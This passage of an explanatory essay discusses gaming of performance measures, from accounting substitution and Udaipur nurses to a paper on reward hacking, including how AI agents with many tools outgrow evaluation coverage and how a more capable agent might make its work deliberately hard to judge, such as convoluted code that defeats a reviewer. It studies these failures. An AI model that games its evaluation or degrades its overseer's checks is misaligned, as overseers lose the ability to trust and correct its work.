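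In an invented example, a company wants an extra $50 million of profit and plans to find $30 million by cutting research. If the cuts save only $20 million, its accountants have to find the other $30 million by changing accounting estimates. If the cuts save $40 million, they need only $10 million. Zang found that managers adjusted their accounting according to how much they had achieved through real manipulation, such as cutting research. This is better evidence of substitution than a change over time, because it links the two methods within the same company and year.

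Investors did not necessarily gain from the shift. More accurate accounts are valuable, but a company that cuts useful research to reach a profit forecast loses the benefits of that research, whereas changing an estimate mostly moves profit from one year to another. An auditor can challenge an estimate but can hardly order a company to do more research.

### When a better evaluation stops helping

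In these examples, gaming and tampering are both available from the start, and the measured party picks the cheaper. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* suggests instead that the balance between them shifts as an agent becomes more capable. The paper's first result concerns what it calls the Goodhart regime, in which the agent cannot affect the evaluation. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent values each aspect at

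λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it,

(1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

Here *w* is how much the aspect matters to the overseer, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the overseer's real aims.

Suppose a hospital department has 100 hours to divide between speed and thoroughness. Speed and thoroughness matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the best division is 50 hours each. The ministry measures only speed, with *r* and *w* both equal to 1 and λ at 0.5. The department then values speed at 1 and thoroughness at 0.5, and spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on thoroughness. Total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4. If the ministry also measures thoroughness and rewards it equally, the department goes back to 50 hours each, so a broader evaluation corrects this kind of gaming.

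However, broader evaluation can require many more checks. For an AI agent with several tools, the evaluator should check each tool and how the tools work together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools give 10 + 9 = 19 things to check, and 100 tools give 100 + 990 = 1,090. An overseer who can make two checks per tool could cover everything with ten tools but only 18 per cent with 100. The paper proves that coverage shrinks towards zero as tools multiply if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

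In the Campbell regime, the agent degrades the evaluation by producing outputs that are harder to judge. This is narrower than reward tampering because the paper explicitly excludes editing the evaluator's code. A coding agent might fall under this regime if it wrote a program so convoluted that a reviewer gave up, but not if it rewrote its tests.

The paper conjectures that there is a threshold of capability below which an agent puts all its effort into the work. Effort has diminishing returns, so an agent capable of little effort gains more from working than from confusing its evaluator. A more capable agent can finish the most valuable work and still have effort left, and at some point it gains more from using that effort to confuse the evaluator. The paper suggests that just above the threshold, a more capable agent might even leave the overseer worse off. If such a threshold exists,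 a broader evaluation would be the right remedy for agents below it, while agents above it would require an evaluation that is harder to degrade. This is the boldest argument for treating the two failures differently, because an overseer could use the threshold to decide when to switch remedies.

The paper states that this argument is only partly proved. The argument assumes that evaluations never get better at covering an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which the paper calls plausible but not undeniable. It also assumes that the payoff from confusing the evaluator grows with capability. Even with both assumptions, the partial proof shows only that the two payoffs cross at some level of capability. If they crossed more than once, an agent might start to degrade its evaluation, stop, and start again as it became more capable, so there would be no single threshold.

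The paper also claims that nobody has cleanly observed agents degrading their own contract in human organisations. The nurses of Udaipur are a strong counterexample. Their contract tied their pay to attendance, and within about a year and a half they and their supervisors had made it meaningless without changing its wording. The evidence is unusually clean because the economists had chosen the monitored centres at random, and unannounced visits gave them a true attendance figure to compare with the official one.

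The exempt days fit the paper's description well, even if smashing a machine is too direct, like editing the evaluator's code. The nurses replaced work at a desk, which the machine could register, with supposed work in the villages, which nobody could check. A better objection is that the supervisors, who ran the scheme, did much of the damage. But they were also agents, because they answered to the district head who had ordered it.

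The nurses' behaviour is not evidence for the threshold. They undermined the scheme after some months, but nothing suggests they had become more capable by then. They may have learned how to get around the machines, or found out their supervisors would not punish them. Testing for a threshold would mean giving agents of increasing ability the same task and evaluator, and measuring how much effort each puts into making its work hard to judge.
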